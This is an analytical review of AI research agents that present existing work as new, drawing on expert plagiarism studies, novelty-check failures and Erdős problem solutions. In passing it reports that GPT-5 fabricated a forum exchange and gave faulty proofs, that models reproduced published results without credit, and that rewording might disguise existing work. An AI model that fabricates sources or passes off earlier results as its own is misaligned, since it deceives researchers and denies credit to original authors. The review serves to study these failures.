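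Even without these problems, 50 documents would give only a rough estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval around 24% would run from about 14% to 37% if the documents were a random sample. They were not, and 40 of them came from a single agent, so the figure does not generalize to other agent designs or to the much stronger models of late 2026.

Gupta and Pruthi argue that 24% is a lower bound because only one expert examined each new proposal, and a second might have found sources the first missed. They are probably right that some copying went undetected. But the study cannot rule out that the experts' choice of proposals or the judgement of similarity pushed the figure up, so 24% may not be a lower bound.

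### The missing human comparison

Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, disputed the charge that its system had used earlier methods without credit. According to ISG, the Siegen group led by Joeran Beel, Sakana's team argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. This account is second-hand and comes from an involved party, since Kan mentions in *What counts as plagiarism?* working with Beel on an evaluation of the AI Scientist.

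The reply does not dispute the overlaps, and its strength depends on how serious each omission is. Adding a citation is enough when a paper leaves out related work but contributes something of its own, but not when the missing paper already contains its whole method, because it then has little left to claim. DualDiff is somewhere between these cases, since Park's paper covers the experts and the gate but not the use of two resolutions.

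Adding citations automatically is also difficult. In preliminary tests, the researchers asked language models to write proposals with references, and the models typically cited a few well-known papers. Those would rarely include a source as specific as Lin's.

The study cannot show whether such overlaps are as common among human authors, because the experts did not score any human-written proposals. One peer reviewer called this its first weakness. Gupta and Pruthi agreed and offered a quick substitute. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet find every concern about plagiarism in reviews of human-written papers from PeerRead, a public collection, and rate each one on the same scale. Reviewers had raised concerns equivalent to a 4 or 5 for 0.8% of papers at ACL 2017, 1.8% at NeurIPS 2017, 5.3% at CoNLL 2016 and 6.3% at ICLR 2017. Together that is about 33 of 990 papers, or 3%.

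The comparison is weak by the study's own reasoning, because the PeerRead reviewers were doing ordinary peer review, without instructions to presume copying, and the study's main argument is that experts in this position overlook it. The 3% may be low because human authors copy less, or because the reviewers weren't looking for copying. A fair comparison would give human and AI proposals to the same experts, with instructions to presume copying in both. The study could have included the four human proposals that Si and colleagues had published alongside the four AI proposals it used. Four would have been too few to establish a rate, but they could have shown whether experts who presume copying also find close precedents for human ideas.

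Hiding which proposals came from people would have taken some care. In a side experiment, Gupta and Pruthi trained a simple program on the words in titles, and it correctly told human papers from AI proposals 94.2% of the time. With abstracts added, accuracy was 98.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 97.6% for GPT-4o. An expert who had read a few AI proposals might also have learned to spot them. Si and colleagues had reduced this problem by rewriting all proposals in one style.

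Another peer reviewer suggested including proposals known to be original. Experts' scores on those would have shown how often a suspicious reader reports a match where none exists. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the experts had rated two AI documents as completely novel, and promised to show these documents in an appendix. That does not answer the point, because the ratings came from the same experts whose judgement was in question.

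As a fallback, the study argues that even if people copied as often as AI systems, AI makes such papers so easy to produce that they could overwhelm peer review. This is a good reason to worry about volume, but it drops the claim that AI output is less original than human work.

### Whether "plagiarism" is the right word

The experts received a definition of plagiarism as presenting ideas from another source as one's own without full acknowledgement, whether or not the original author consents. It does not mention intent, so a person can plagiarize by accident. Gupta and Pruthi told a reviewer that they knew of no standard scale for plagiarism in research, but that "accidental plagiarism" was a common term and "mosaic plagiarism" corresponded to their score of 4. The reviewer, however, had written that it may be acceptable for a person to forget or reinvent existing work, but not to steal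 ideas without credit.

Park seems to have made a similar distinction. The study reports that Park's team confirmed its assessment of DualDiff. According to ISG, however, Park described a manuscript that closely resembled the team's method but was not identical enough to count as plagiarism. Both accounts can be accurate if Park accepted the similarity score but thought "plagiarism" was too strong a word. Other authors who confirmed a match may have meant the same, so it is safer to treat the 24% as a measure of uncredited overlap than of plagiarism.

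In discussing the resonance graph, Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the rewording may be "adversarial behavior", meaning that the model has learned to disguise existing work. They did not test this. As they pointed out to a reviewer, Si and colleagues' agent instructs the model not to copy or build on the papers it retrieves. A model that responded by changing the wording but keeping the ideas would produce the same text without any aim to deceive.

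The study also can't establish where the overlap came from. The model may have reproduced Lin's method from its training data, or combined standard techniques and arrived at the same design independently. The agent may also have retrieved Lin's paper for inspiration and drawn on it. One peer reviewer raised this last possibility, since an agent that starts from retrieved papers may naturally write proposals that resemble them. The source of the overlap matters for fixing the agent or assigning blame, but the 2023 paper refutes the novelty claim in any case.

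Placing responsibility on the user avoids having to look for intent in a machine. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary that proposes revising definitions of research misconduct to say that people can commit it when using generative AI. Hosseini, who speaks for the commentary, says that users may not know the tool has plagiarised unless they do their own background research and carefully review the output.

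The rule is reasonable for users who never check, but it is less clear what it should require of users who do. Si and colleagues' reviewers were specialists who could search online, but they still did not find Lin's paper. The experts who found such sources often needed more than an hour per document. A user could do some background research, such as reading the obvious related papers and running a few searches, and still submit a copy.

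In *Forget Plagiarism*, Savulescu and Schuklenk (2025) argue for dropping the concept of plagiarism altogether. They say that AI text generation has made it "functionally obsolete", and that what matters in academia now is originality, utility and contribution. Dropping the concept would remove the need to argue about intent, but it would not address the main fault of the resonance graph proposal, which is that its central method was not original.

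## Why automated checks missed the copied papers

All 36 new proposals in the expert study had passed the agent's novelty check, yet seven largely repeated earlier work. Either the search did not return the earlier papers, or it returned them and the model failed to identify the match. Gupta and Pruthi ran a second experiment that helps separate these two failures.

### A test on 480 deliberate copies

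To measure how often automated checks catch copying, the researchers created proposals with known sources. They gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 480 published papers and had it reword each one as a research proposal. They then tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect the copying with three levels of help. With the most help, the model received the source paper along with the copy. With less, it had to search Semantic Scholar for the source, much as the agents of 2024 did. With none, it had to rely on its training.

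| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | about 89% |
| Its own search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Claude recognised 426 of the 480 copied papers when it had the source, 246 when it had to search for it, and six from memory.

The researchers also tried Turnitin and OpenScholar on a smaller set of 36 copies, and neither tool found the source of any of them. Turnitin is a commercial service that universities use to compare students' texts with stored documents. It looks mainly for shared wording, which the rewording had removed. OpenScholar was also available to the human experts for their own searches. An expert who suspects a particular kind of method can ask OpenScholar about it in the field's usual terms, which may be why the tool can help a person but fail as an automatic detector. With only 36 copies,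 finding none is still consistent with a true catch rate of up to about 8%.

Both language models date from 2024, so the percentages don't predict how a model from late 2026 would score. The gap between the first two rows is more likely to last, because a better judge alone would not close it.

The test included only copied proposals, so it couldn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag original ones. GPT-4o's lead over Claude could therefore come from better searching or from a higher tendency to label any proposal as copied. GPT-4o had also written the copies, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

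### How much of the failure was the search

If finding a source and recognising it are independent steps, dividing the catch rate by the recognition rate gives the share of sources the search found. For Claude that is 51.3 / 88.8, or about 58%.

The conclusion holds without assuming independence. It requires only that Claude recognises a source among its search results whenever it would have recognised that source if given it directly. Any source that Claude found but failed to recognise must then be among the 11.2% it missed even when given the paper. The search therefore found between 51.3% and 62.5% of the sources. Of the 48.7% of copies that Claude missed, search failures account for at least 37.5 percentage points and poor judgement for at most 11.2.

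A search returns the source paper among dozens of other abstracts, so Claude may have overlooked some papers that it would have recognised on their own. If so, faulty judgement explains more of the misses.

The same division gives about 77% for GPT-4o, but this probably overstates how well it searched. GPT-4o caught about a third of the copies from memory alone, so some of its successes may not have depended on the search.

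Gupta and Pruthi call retrieval the bottleneck, and the first calculation supports this for Claude. A perfect judge would have raised Claude's catch rate from 51% to 58%, while a perfect search would have raised it to 89%. A later test by Liu and colleagues also suggests retrieval is the bottleneck. When they included the source paper among 20 papers given to the checks used by the AI Scientist and by Si and colleagues' agent, both checks rejected all 380 disguised copies. However, both also rejected many proposals whose source was not among the papers.

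### Why a search misses its target

The area chair who summarized the peer reviews of Gupta and Pruthi's paper asked for more models and more analysis of the errors. The test measures how often the search failed, but not how many failures each possible cause explains. The causes are fairly clear from how the checks work.

The model writes its queries from the proposal, so they include its invented terms, such as "resonance graph". The model can use general terms instead, such as "uncertainty in language models", but those match many papers, and each query returns only ten.

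Even a successful query may return too little text to show the match. The 2024 checks read titles and abstracts, but an abstract often describes a problem and a result and leaves the method to the body of the paper. *Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons why it is hard to find a paper from an idea, along with differences in terminology. Such a miss is also hard to classify as a failure of search or of judgement, because the search has found the source but the judge has no way to recognise it from the text returned.

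The number of queries matters too. In the 480-paper test, the model had at most five rounds, which gave it up to 50 papers, half of what the AI Scientist allows. A higher cap helps only if the later queries differ from the earlier ones. A model that searches only with the proposal's own terms can use up ten rounds without finding earlier work that describes the same idea in different words.

A fourth cause is the rule for rejecting proposals. Si and colleagues' agent drops a proposal only if a single paper is equivalent to it, so a mixture of several papers can pass even if the search finds all of them. Three of the seven new proposals with confirmed overlap were such mixtures.

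### Why the test was easier than practice

Each copy in the 480-paper test had exactly one source, so the test included no mixtures. Every source also came from the same kind of Semantic Scholar search that the detectors used, so a suitable query could always find it. But the precedent for an agent's real idea may be in a thesis, a textbook or a paper that the search engine does not index. Finally, GPT-4o wrote the copies from abstracts alone, so whatever it copied was in the abstract and available to the detectors. The resonance graph proposal, however, matched its source in the details of the method.

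The test was harder than practice in other respects. The detectors had fewer rounds of searching than the AI Scientist, and GPT-4o deliberately reworded the papers, which nobody had asked the research agents to do. The 51% may therefore not apply to a working agent. The expert study is a more direct way to estimate how well a check performed in use.

### A ceiling for the check in use

Si and colleagues' check caught at most 5% of the copied proposals. This limit follows from the share of proposals that the filters removed and the share of the remaining proposals that the experts found to be copies.

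Take 1,000 proposals. The filters remove ten and pass 990, of which 19%, or about 192, are copies. If all ten removed proposals were copies too, there were 202 copies in total and the check caught ten of them, or 5%. In general, if d is the share of proposals removed and s is the share of survivors with prior work, the catch rate r satisfies

r ≤ d / [d + (1−d)s]

The real rate was probably lower, since some removals may have been false alarms and the experts may have missed copies in what was left.

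The inputs are rough, so it is worth seeing how far the ceiling moves when they change:

| Assumption | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1% removed, 7 of 36 survivors copied | 5% |
| 1% removed, counting only the 4 direct copies | 8% |
| 1% removed, no copies among the 24 proposals that the experts did not pick | 8% |
| 2% removed, 7 of 36 survivors copied | 9% |
| 2% removed, no copies among the 24 that the experts did not pick | 15% |

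The second row is the fairest to the check, because the check's rule was designed to find direct copies. The third row allows for the fact that the experts could choose which proposals to examine. Chance also matters, because there were only 36 proposals. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of copies runs from about 10% to 35%, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 9% down to 3%.

Under any of these assumptions, the check falls far short of the 51% that Claude reached in the controlled test. Mixtures account for some of the difference, and the agent's instruction not to copy retrieved papers may account for more. If the model followed that instruction by avoiding the obvious matches, the remaining copies had sources that a similar search was unlikely to find.

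The calculation covers only one agent and assumes the confirmed similarity scores are correct. If those scores were too high, there were fewer copies and the ceiling should be higher.

### Known techniques that the AI Scientist called new

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently evaluated the AI Scientist's check in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the AI Scientist with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and had it research recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy these programs use, and supplied working code that predicts film ratings.

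The system judged ten ideas it had generated and two seed ideas that the researchers had to provide, and it labelled all 12 as novel. The researchers had chosen seed ideas that they knew were not entirely new. One was to adapt the learning rate, the size of the steps by which a model learns, during training. They also describe two of the generated ideas as existing techniques. One is hybrid matrix factorisation, and the other is micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training a model in many small steps, each based on a few examples. Micro-batching works through those examples in smaller groups.

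Beel and colleagues say the wrong labels probably came from matching keywords without any deeper synthesis of the literature. This is plausible, but unlike Gupta and Pruthi, they did not examine the search separately from the judgement. A query for micro-batching could have returned the right papers, and GPT-4o could then have labelled the idea novel because it aimed to save energy in a recommender system. Beel and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the ideas may be new within recommender systems. If so, part of the problem was giving a whole proposal a single label.

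The AI Scientist's mistake about the other seed idea, e-fold cross-validation, is harder to excuse. Researchers often estimate how well a model will perform using k-fold cross-validation, which trains it k times on different parts of the data. E-fold cross-validation saves computing power by choosing the number of repetitions as it goes. Earlier papers available on Semantic Scholar used the same name, but the AI Scientist still called the idea novel and cited none of them in the paper it wrote.

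A search for the idea's own name should have been enough, so changed vocabulary cannot explain this miss. The model may have decided before searching properly, which its prompt allows, or it may have read the relevant abstracts and dismissed them, and the label alone does not show which.

The seven papers that the system completed cited a median of five works each, and only five of their 34 references were from 2020 or later. Citing so little recent work gives readers few leads for checking the system's claims of novelty.

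The evaluation covered one field, one dataset and one piece of starting code, and 12 ideas are too few to estimate a rate. The researchers also note that the system had sometimes marked ideas as not novel in earlier trials. Their result shows that the check could miss well-known techniques in a field its makers had not chosen, once even when the idea and the existing technique had the same name.

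### Searching with newer tools

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 480-paper test using late-2026 models and an open literature search, though several 2026 projects cover parts of it.

The closest is *Idea2Prior*, a system that looks for the papers most similar to an informal idea. Yang, Tao and Huang's system builds a pool of candidates from web searches, Semantic Scholar and papers a model recalls, then follows citations from the best ones, so it can reach papers that use different terms. A model ranks up to 60 candidates from their abstracts and from passages of up to five full papers. In October 2026 the researchers compared it with the Deep Research tools of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the web at length before answering. GPT-6 Astra wrote the test queries, each describing an existing paper in varying detail without naming it. A detailed query might describe how to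 infer a neighbourhood's fuzzy edges from locations that residents contribute, while a vague one might describe only the need for maps to leave room for disagreement about where a neighbourhood ends.

The table shows how often each system put the intended paper among its top five:

| Detail in the query | Idea2Prior | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Less | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
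| Least | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Total | 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Yang and colleagues disclose several reasons for caution. One of ChatGPT's hits was credited by convention rather than observed, so its observed total is 12. On the most detailed queries, Idea2Prior at first found five of the ten papers, and reached nine after the researchers reran attempts that had broken down. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have been on during some of the testing. Some queries share target papers, so there were fewer than 30 separate problems.

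These figures are not directly comparable with the 58% from 2025. Ranking in the top five is harder than appearing among 50 results, and a vague query may fit several papers equally well. But the prompt also stated that a matching paper existed and gave the range of years, information that a novelty check doesn't have. Even with these hints, the three systems missed the target in roughly half of the cases or more, so better models had not eliminated the search problem by October 2026.

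The systems also returned quite different papers. Any two of them shared between 6% and 34% of their top five results, depending on the level of detail. A paper missing from one system's list could easily be on another's, so basing a novelty claim on a single tool is risky.

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a novelty check designed to handle differences in vocabulary. It breaks a biological question into parts, such as the treatment and its target, and searches for combinations of their synonyms. A second search compares meanings to find papers that use non-standard terms. This should work well in biology, where a protein may have several established names. It is less clear that a list of synonyms would lead from "resonance graph" to "weighted adjacency matrix", because the agent invented the first term.

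Progress has been clearer on articles that combine several papers. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task at PAN, a series of text analysis competitions. Language models merged two to four scientific papers into each new article, and six teams tried to find the sources of 200 such articles among 100,000 papers. The best system placed 85% of the sources in its top ten results and 96% in its top hundred.

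The winning team searched for each sentence separately and then combined the results. It had tried longer passages, up to the whole document, but single sentences worked best. This makes sense when a document mixes several sources, because a query based on the whole document averages them together, while a sentence about one borrowed method points to the paper that the method came from. A novelty check could likewise search for each component of a proposal, but it would also have to drop the rule that a single paper must match the whole idea.

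The 85% is an optimistic estimate of how well such a check would work on a research proposal. Every source was in the collection, and full-length articles contain far more sentences to search with than a short proposal. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also selected articles that kept recoverable traces of their sources. They noticed that language models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase, and used matching numbers as one of their simple comparison methods. That method has no results to compare when a proposal describes an experiment that nobody has run.

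### Whether newer agents copy less

A weak check would matter less if newer agents rarely produced copies. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) argue that more elaborate agents can reduce copying. Six experts rated research plans from five kinds of agent. Two agents, one modelled on Google's Co-Scientist and one built on Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, while a simpler agent that only criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17.

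But Saraogi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the expert search for copying or run any automated comparison with the literature. Their evidence is only that the work seemed novel to raters, and the resonance graph proposal had also impressed its reviewers. Each agent received only six ratings, so even the ranking is uncertain.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) does compare proposals with earlier papers, using an automated judge to check whether the nearest papers in a fixed collection already state each proposal's problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, repeated earlier literature less than human papers from 2026 did. The difference was largest for approaches and research plans, which the human papers repeated many times more often.

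The study warns that this does not make the proposals more original than the published work. The 480-paper test gives another reason for caution. The comparison depends on finding the nearest earlier papers, and it may miss the source of a proposal that gives an old method a new name. Human authors usually keep the established terms for the methods they build on, so it would find their overlaps more easily. Some of the AI proposals' apparent advantage could therefore come from their vocabulary.

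## Mathematics problems reported as newly solved that already had solutions, 2025 to 2026

Whether a mathematics problem had already been solved is usually a clearer question than whether one research proposal copies another, which is often a matter of degree. A problem has an exact statement, and an earlier proof either settles it or doesn't. Most of the known cases concern the Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website, which has a busy forum where people check each other's answers.

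The Erdős Problems website listed some solved problems as open even before people gave its problems to AI systems in large numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were already years old.

### The GPT-5 announcement of October 2025

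In autumn 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for published solutions to Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke posted that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

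Bloom's site did list the problems as open, so Sellke's wording was accurate, but other people had already solved them, which made Weil's false. The phrase "found solutions" added to the confusion because it can mean either locating an existing proof or devising a new one. The Decoder faults another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, for using the phrase when he knew what the model had done.

Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found references Bloom hadn't known about, and "open" on the site meant only that Bloom personally knew of no paper with a solution. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

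Weil therefore made the false novelty claim. The mathematicians had asked GPT-5 for existing solutions, and it had given them references to earlier papers. A person left out the credit to those papers when summarising the work. Olson (2025) nevertheless blamed the model in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, writing that it had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own".

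### What the literature search had found

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes several impressive searches. The model found the existing solution to problem 339 on its first attempt from a screenshot of the problem's web page, although forum participants had discussed the problem without finding it.

Erdős Problem 515 concerns integrals along a path to infinity for a class of complex functions. GPT-5 found the answer in a 1984 paper that proves a more general theorem about subharmonic functions and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. A keyword search would probably have failed, because the most recognisable part of the problem is a formula and the paper uses different vocabulary. The model later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

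The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke. The published review of that paper did not mention it. Most of the underlying work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

Problem 750 concerns graphs, which are networks of points and links, and asks for large sets of points with no links between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper that led to a partial answer, but it also had to take a small logical step. The paper guarantees a large part of the network that splits into two groups with no links inside either group, and GPT-5 used the larger group as the set the problem asks for.

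These successes were chosen for display, so they don't show how often a language model finds existing prior work. They do show that it can find prior work that uses different vocabulary or appears only in a passing remark, which the automated checks of 2024 often missed. But the task was easier in one respect, because an Erdős problem has a fixed statement to search for.

Bloom, Terence Tao and others also began recording on the website when a search with GPT-5 or another model found no existing solution. Bubeck and colleagues call such a result a "soft certificate" that the literature is unlikely to contain one. Nobody appears to have measured how often these searches find a solution when the literature does contain one.

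### A proof that matched Noga Alon's

Bubeck and colleagues also report a case in which GPT-5 left out the source. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years.

Given n points, a clique is a set of at least two of them together with every pair inside the set. A parity check is a collection of pairs of points, and it detects a clique if the clique contains an odd number of those pairs. The smallest number of checks that together detect every clique is n/2, rounded down.

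With three points, one check containing all three pairs is enough, because every clique contains either one pair or three. Four points need two checks. A single check would have to contain all six pairs, since each pair is itself a clique, but then the clique on all four points would contain six chosen pairs, an even number, and go undetected.

GPT-5 quickly found a simple argument that about n checks are enough, then claimed that no smaller number would do. It gave several faulty arguments for this and invented an internet forum exchange in which one of the two researchers had asked the question and received the answer n. When the researchers challenged it, the model produced a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary.

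The proof represents a set of points as a string of zeros and ones. Each check becomes a quadratic equation that holds when the check fails to detect the set. One more equation, of degree one, restricts the solutions to sets of even size. The empty set satisfies all the equations, and the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical result, guarantees a second solution if there are more variables than the sum of the equations' degrees. With r checks and n variables, this condition is 2r + 1 < n. When it holds, there is a non-empty set of even size that no check detects. This set has at least two points, so it forms a clique.

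Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction, without GPT-5's help, showing that n/2 checks are also enough. They were excited to have an exact answer, with GPT-5 having proved that n/2 checks are necessary. But they soon learned that Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician, had posted the same result nearly three years earlier. His proof that n/2 checks are enough was different from theirs, but his proof that they are necessary was exactly the same as GPT-5's.

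After learning of Alon's paper, the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question. It gave the right answer and named the paper and the theorem. Asking a model separately for a proof and for earlier work is an easy precaution, but one success is weak evidence that it would usually work, especially since the researchers already knew what to look for.

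### A Christmas claim and a 1977 paper

In December 2025, two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, were giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. According to Quanta Magazine, he wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" this was the first Erdős problem with no previous human solution that a language model had solved fully autonomously.

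A few hours later another forum user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto acknowledged the mistake, said it was the second of its kind, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" made the claim honest but gave readers little information about how thorough the search behind it was. The write-up of problem 728 a few weeks later was more informative because it named the person who had searched.

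### The study of 700 problems

A Google DeepMind study by Feng and 23 co-authors, including Barreto, is the best-documented attempt to sort new solutions from old ones. They ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. An automated check of the written proofs removed most of the output, and human experts looked at the rest.

| Stage | Number |
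|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Candidate solutions after the automated check | 212 |
| Candidates that experts graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 200 candidate solutions graded, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were mathematically valid but relied on an interpretation of the problem that missed its point. Most of the remaining 13 were for problems that already had a solution in the literature.

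The abstract of the study's third version lists five new solutions and eight existing ones, but the detailed classification lists only four as apparently new, the same number Quanta Magazine gives. Some of those four are only partial answers. Problem 1040, for instance, has two parts, and Aletheia answered the first with a simple example but got the second wrong.

According to the classification, Aletheia found five of the 13 solutions in the literature and worked out four others that experts later traced to an earlier source. Half of the eight solutions it seemed to have worked out itself were therefore already known, though eight is far too few for a reliable rate. Anyone who had checked the proofs but not the literature would have reported twice as many discoveries.

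Feng and colleagues consider it rare for human researchers to re-solve a problem that already has a solution. They think it was common here because the problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. This makes sense, because a mathematician usually works on questions that other specialists follow, and is likely to hear if someone solves one. Aletheia attempted every problem on a long list, and the ones it could solve tended to be the easiest, which earlier mathematicians were also most likely to have solved in passing.

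Nobody appears to have counted how often human mathematicians unknowingly repeat published results, so the comparison relies on professional experience. The site listed these problems as open because human searchers had also missed the earlier solutions.

### Four results with earlier sources

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients, which are the middle numbers in every second row of Pascal's triangle: 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. It asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of distinct numbers from this sequence to be equal. Aletheia answered no, with a formula that gives a new example for every whole number k from 3 upwards. For k = 3 the formula gives

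20 × 70 × (100 choose 50) = 6 × 924 × (98 choose 49)

The solution was essentially identical to one for a question in a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A participant in a forum discussion of the question called it "too easy". The source was public and more than a decade old, but someone searching research papers on an Erdős problem would have had little reason to look there.

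Erdős problem 659 asks whether a set of points in the plane can have few different distances overall, even though any four of its points determine at least three distances. A 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer contains essentially the same result as Aletheia's proof. The post doesn't discuss one of the possible arrangements of four points, because Sheffer wasn't trying to settle Erdős's question. Aletheia's proof covers that case, so its claim to novelty is limited to that small step.

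Aletheia answered the second of problem 935's three questions, which concern the repeated prime factors of products of consecutive integers. Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to the forum on Bloom's website, had posted the same construction there in a comment on problem 367 in November 2025. After the study appeared on 29 January 2026, van Doorn noticed that the question was almost identical to part of problem 367. Feng and colleagues reclassified the result within a week of publication.

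Problem 1089 is to find how many points in d-dimensional space are enough to guarantee at least n different distances. A 1981 paper by two mathematicians named Bannai had already given the answer in a remark. Aletheia cited the sequel, a 1983 paper by the same two and Dennis Stanton, for half of its argument, but did not cite the 1981 paper.

### Rediscovery or reproduction

An agent that presents a known result without citing it may have rediscovered the result independently, or it may have reproduced it from training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The novelty claim is false in both cases, but rediscovery is evidence that the agent can do mathematics at that level, while reproduction may only show that it remembered the result.

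Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs, which record its reasoning and the sources it consulted. They classified a result as an independent rediscovery if the agent hadn't taken the solution directly from the earlier source. They acknowledge that the earlier solution could still have influenced the agent through its training, and that they could not detect this.

If a log shows that an agent opened a paper containing the solution, the agent did not rediscover it independently. A log without the paper rules out copying during the run, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model rediscovered the proof or learned it in training.

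The 1981 paper never appears in the log for problem 1089, so the proof counts as an independent rediscovery under the study's rule. But the sequel, whose bibliographic details are nearly identical, appears many times. This is some reason for suspicion, and Feng and colleagues think the proof is "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism.

Dates can provide better evidence of whether an agent copied a solution. Van Doorn's comment on problem 367 appeared after the knowledge cutoff of the model underlying Aletheia, and according to the log, the agent didn't visit the page. The agent can't have copied the comment unless a later stage of training included it. But Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, so other versions may have been in the training data.

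Bubeck and colleagues describe an experiment with stronger safeguards. Bubeck chose a recent paper about how large a step an optimisation algorithm can take while its progress keeps a certain smooth shape. The paper's first version proved that the shape holds for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change, and the second version raised the limit to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement, and the model proved a limit of 1.5/L.

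GPT-5 Pro very likely worked out the improvement itself. The paper was too recent to be in the model's training data, and the log contained no web search. The model's proof also differed from the one in the paper's second version and gave a weaker result than the 1.75/L that a copy would have reached.

It is less clear whether GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof from memory or derived it independently. Bubeck and colleagues think it reproduced the proof, and the exact match and the paper's age support this. But the model made several failed attempts first, and on other occasions it used the same approach and reached only a weaker bound. This behavior could come from a partial memory of the paper or from trying a standard theorem on a problem that suits it.

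Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by testing models on problems whose solutions have never been public. First Proof, a project described by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research without publishing or posting the proofs. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Those systems can't have memorised the proofs, although they could have drawn on published methods.

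### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

A formal proof would not have exposed any of these overlaps, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether it is new. For example, a second group solved Problem 397 with GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists it among the results that Aristotle formalised in Lean and that turned out to be in the literature already.

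Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out that a proof checker also can't verify that the formal statement captures the intended problem. This matters for the Erdős problems, whose wording is often loose. In a separate Google DeepMind project, an agent formally proved or disproved nine statements from a collection of 353. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements came from only seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. The answer to one part of another, problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved one reading and proved a second, and a third is still open.

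Formal proofs can help with a novelty check indirectly, because experts who don't have to look for errors have more time to look for precedents. Computers could also compare a new formal proof with older ones. Jiang and colleagues mention PriorProof, a tool that tests whether a proof's techniques already occur in a dated collection of formal mathematics, but they caution that a technique missing from the collection isn't necessarily new. Most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose, including the exam question, the blog post and the 1981 remark.

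### How often earlier work turned up

Volunteers kept a public tally of AI contributions to the Erdős problems on a wiki that Tao set up. Jiang and colleagues extracted its figures in September 2026, by which time the page was no longer receiving updates. Its latest data are from 30 June. Three of its categories cover results for which the wiki rates human involvement as not significant:

| Earlier literature with a comparable result | Problems |
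|---|---|
| None found | 57 |
| Found after the AI's solution | 24 |
| Known beforehand | 37 |

The first two rows are the ones relevant to false novelty claims, because they cover the 81 problems for which nobody involved knew of comparable work when the AI produced its answer. Volunteers later found such work for 24 of them, or about 30%.

This figure is rough because the volunteers chose what to include, and the wiki mixes complete solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Categories can overlap, so the two rows may count some problems twice. "Comparable" literature need not contain the whole result, so some of the 24 solutions may have included something new. Not everyone whose solution appears on the wiki publicly claimed to be first.

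The share can also rise, because a problem moves from the first row to the second whenever somebody finds an earlier source. Nobody knows what fraction of the existing sources the volunteers found. If they found 80%, there are 30 sources in total, and six of the 57 apparently new solutions have one that nobody has noticed, so the true share would be 37%. If they found only 60%, there would be 40 sources and the share would be 49%.

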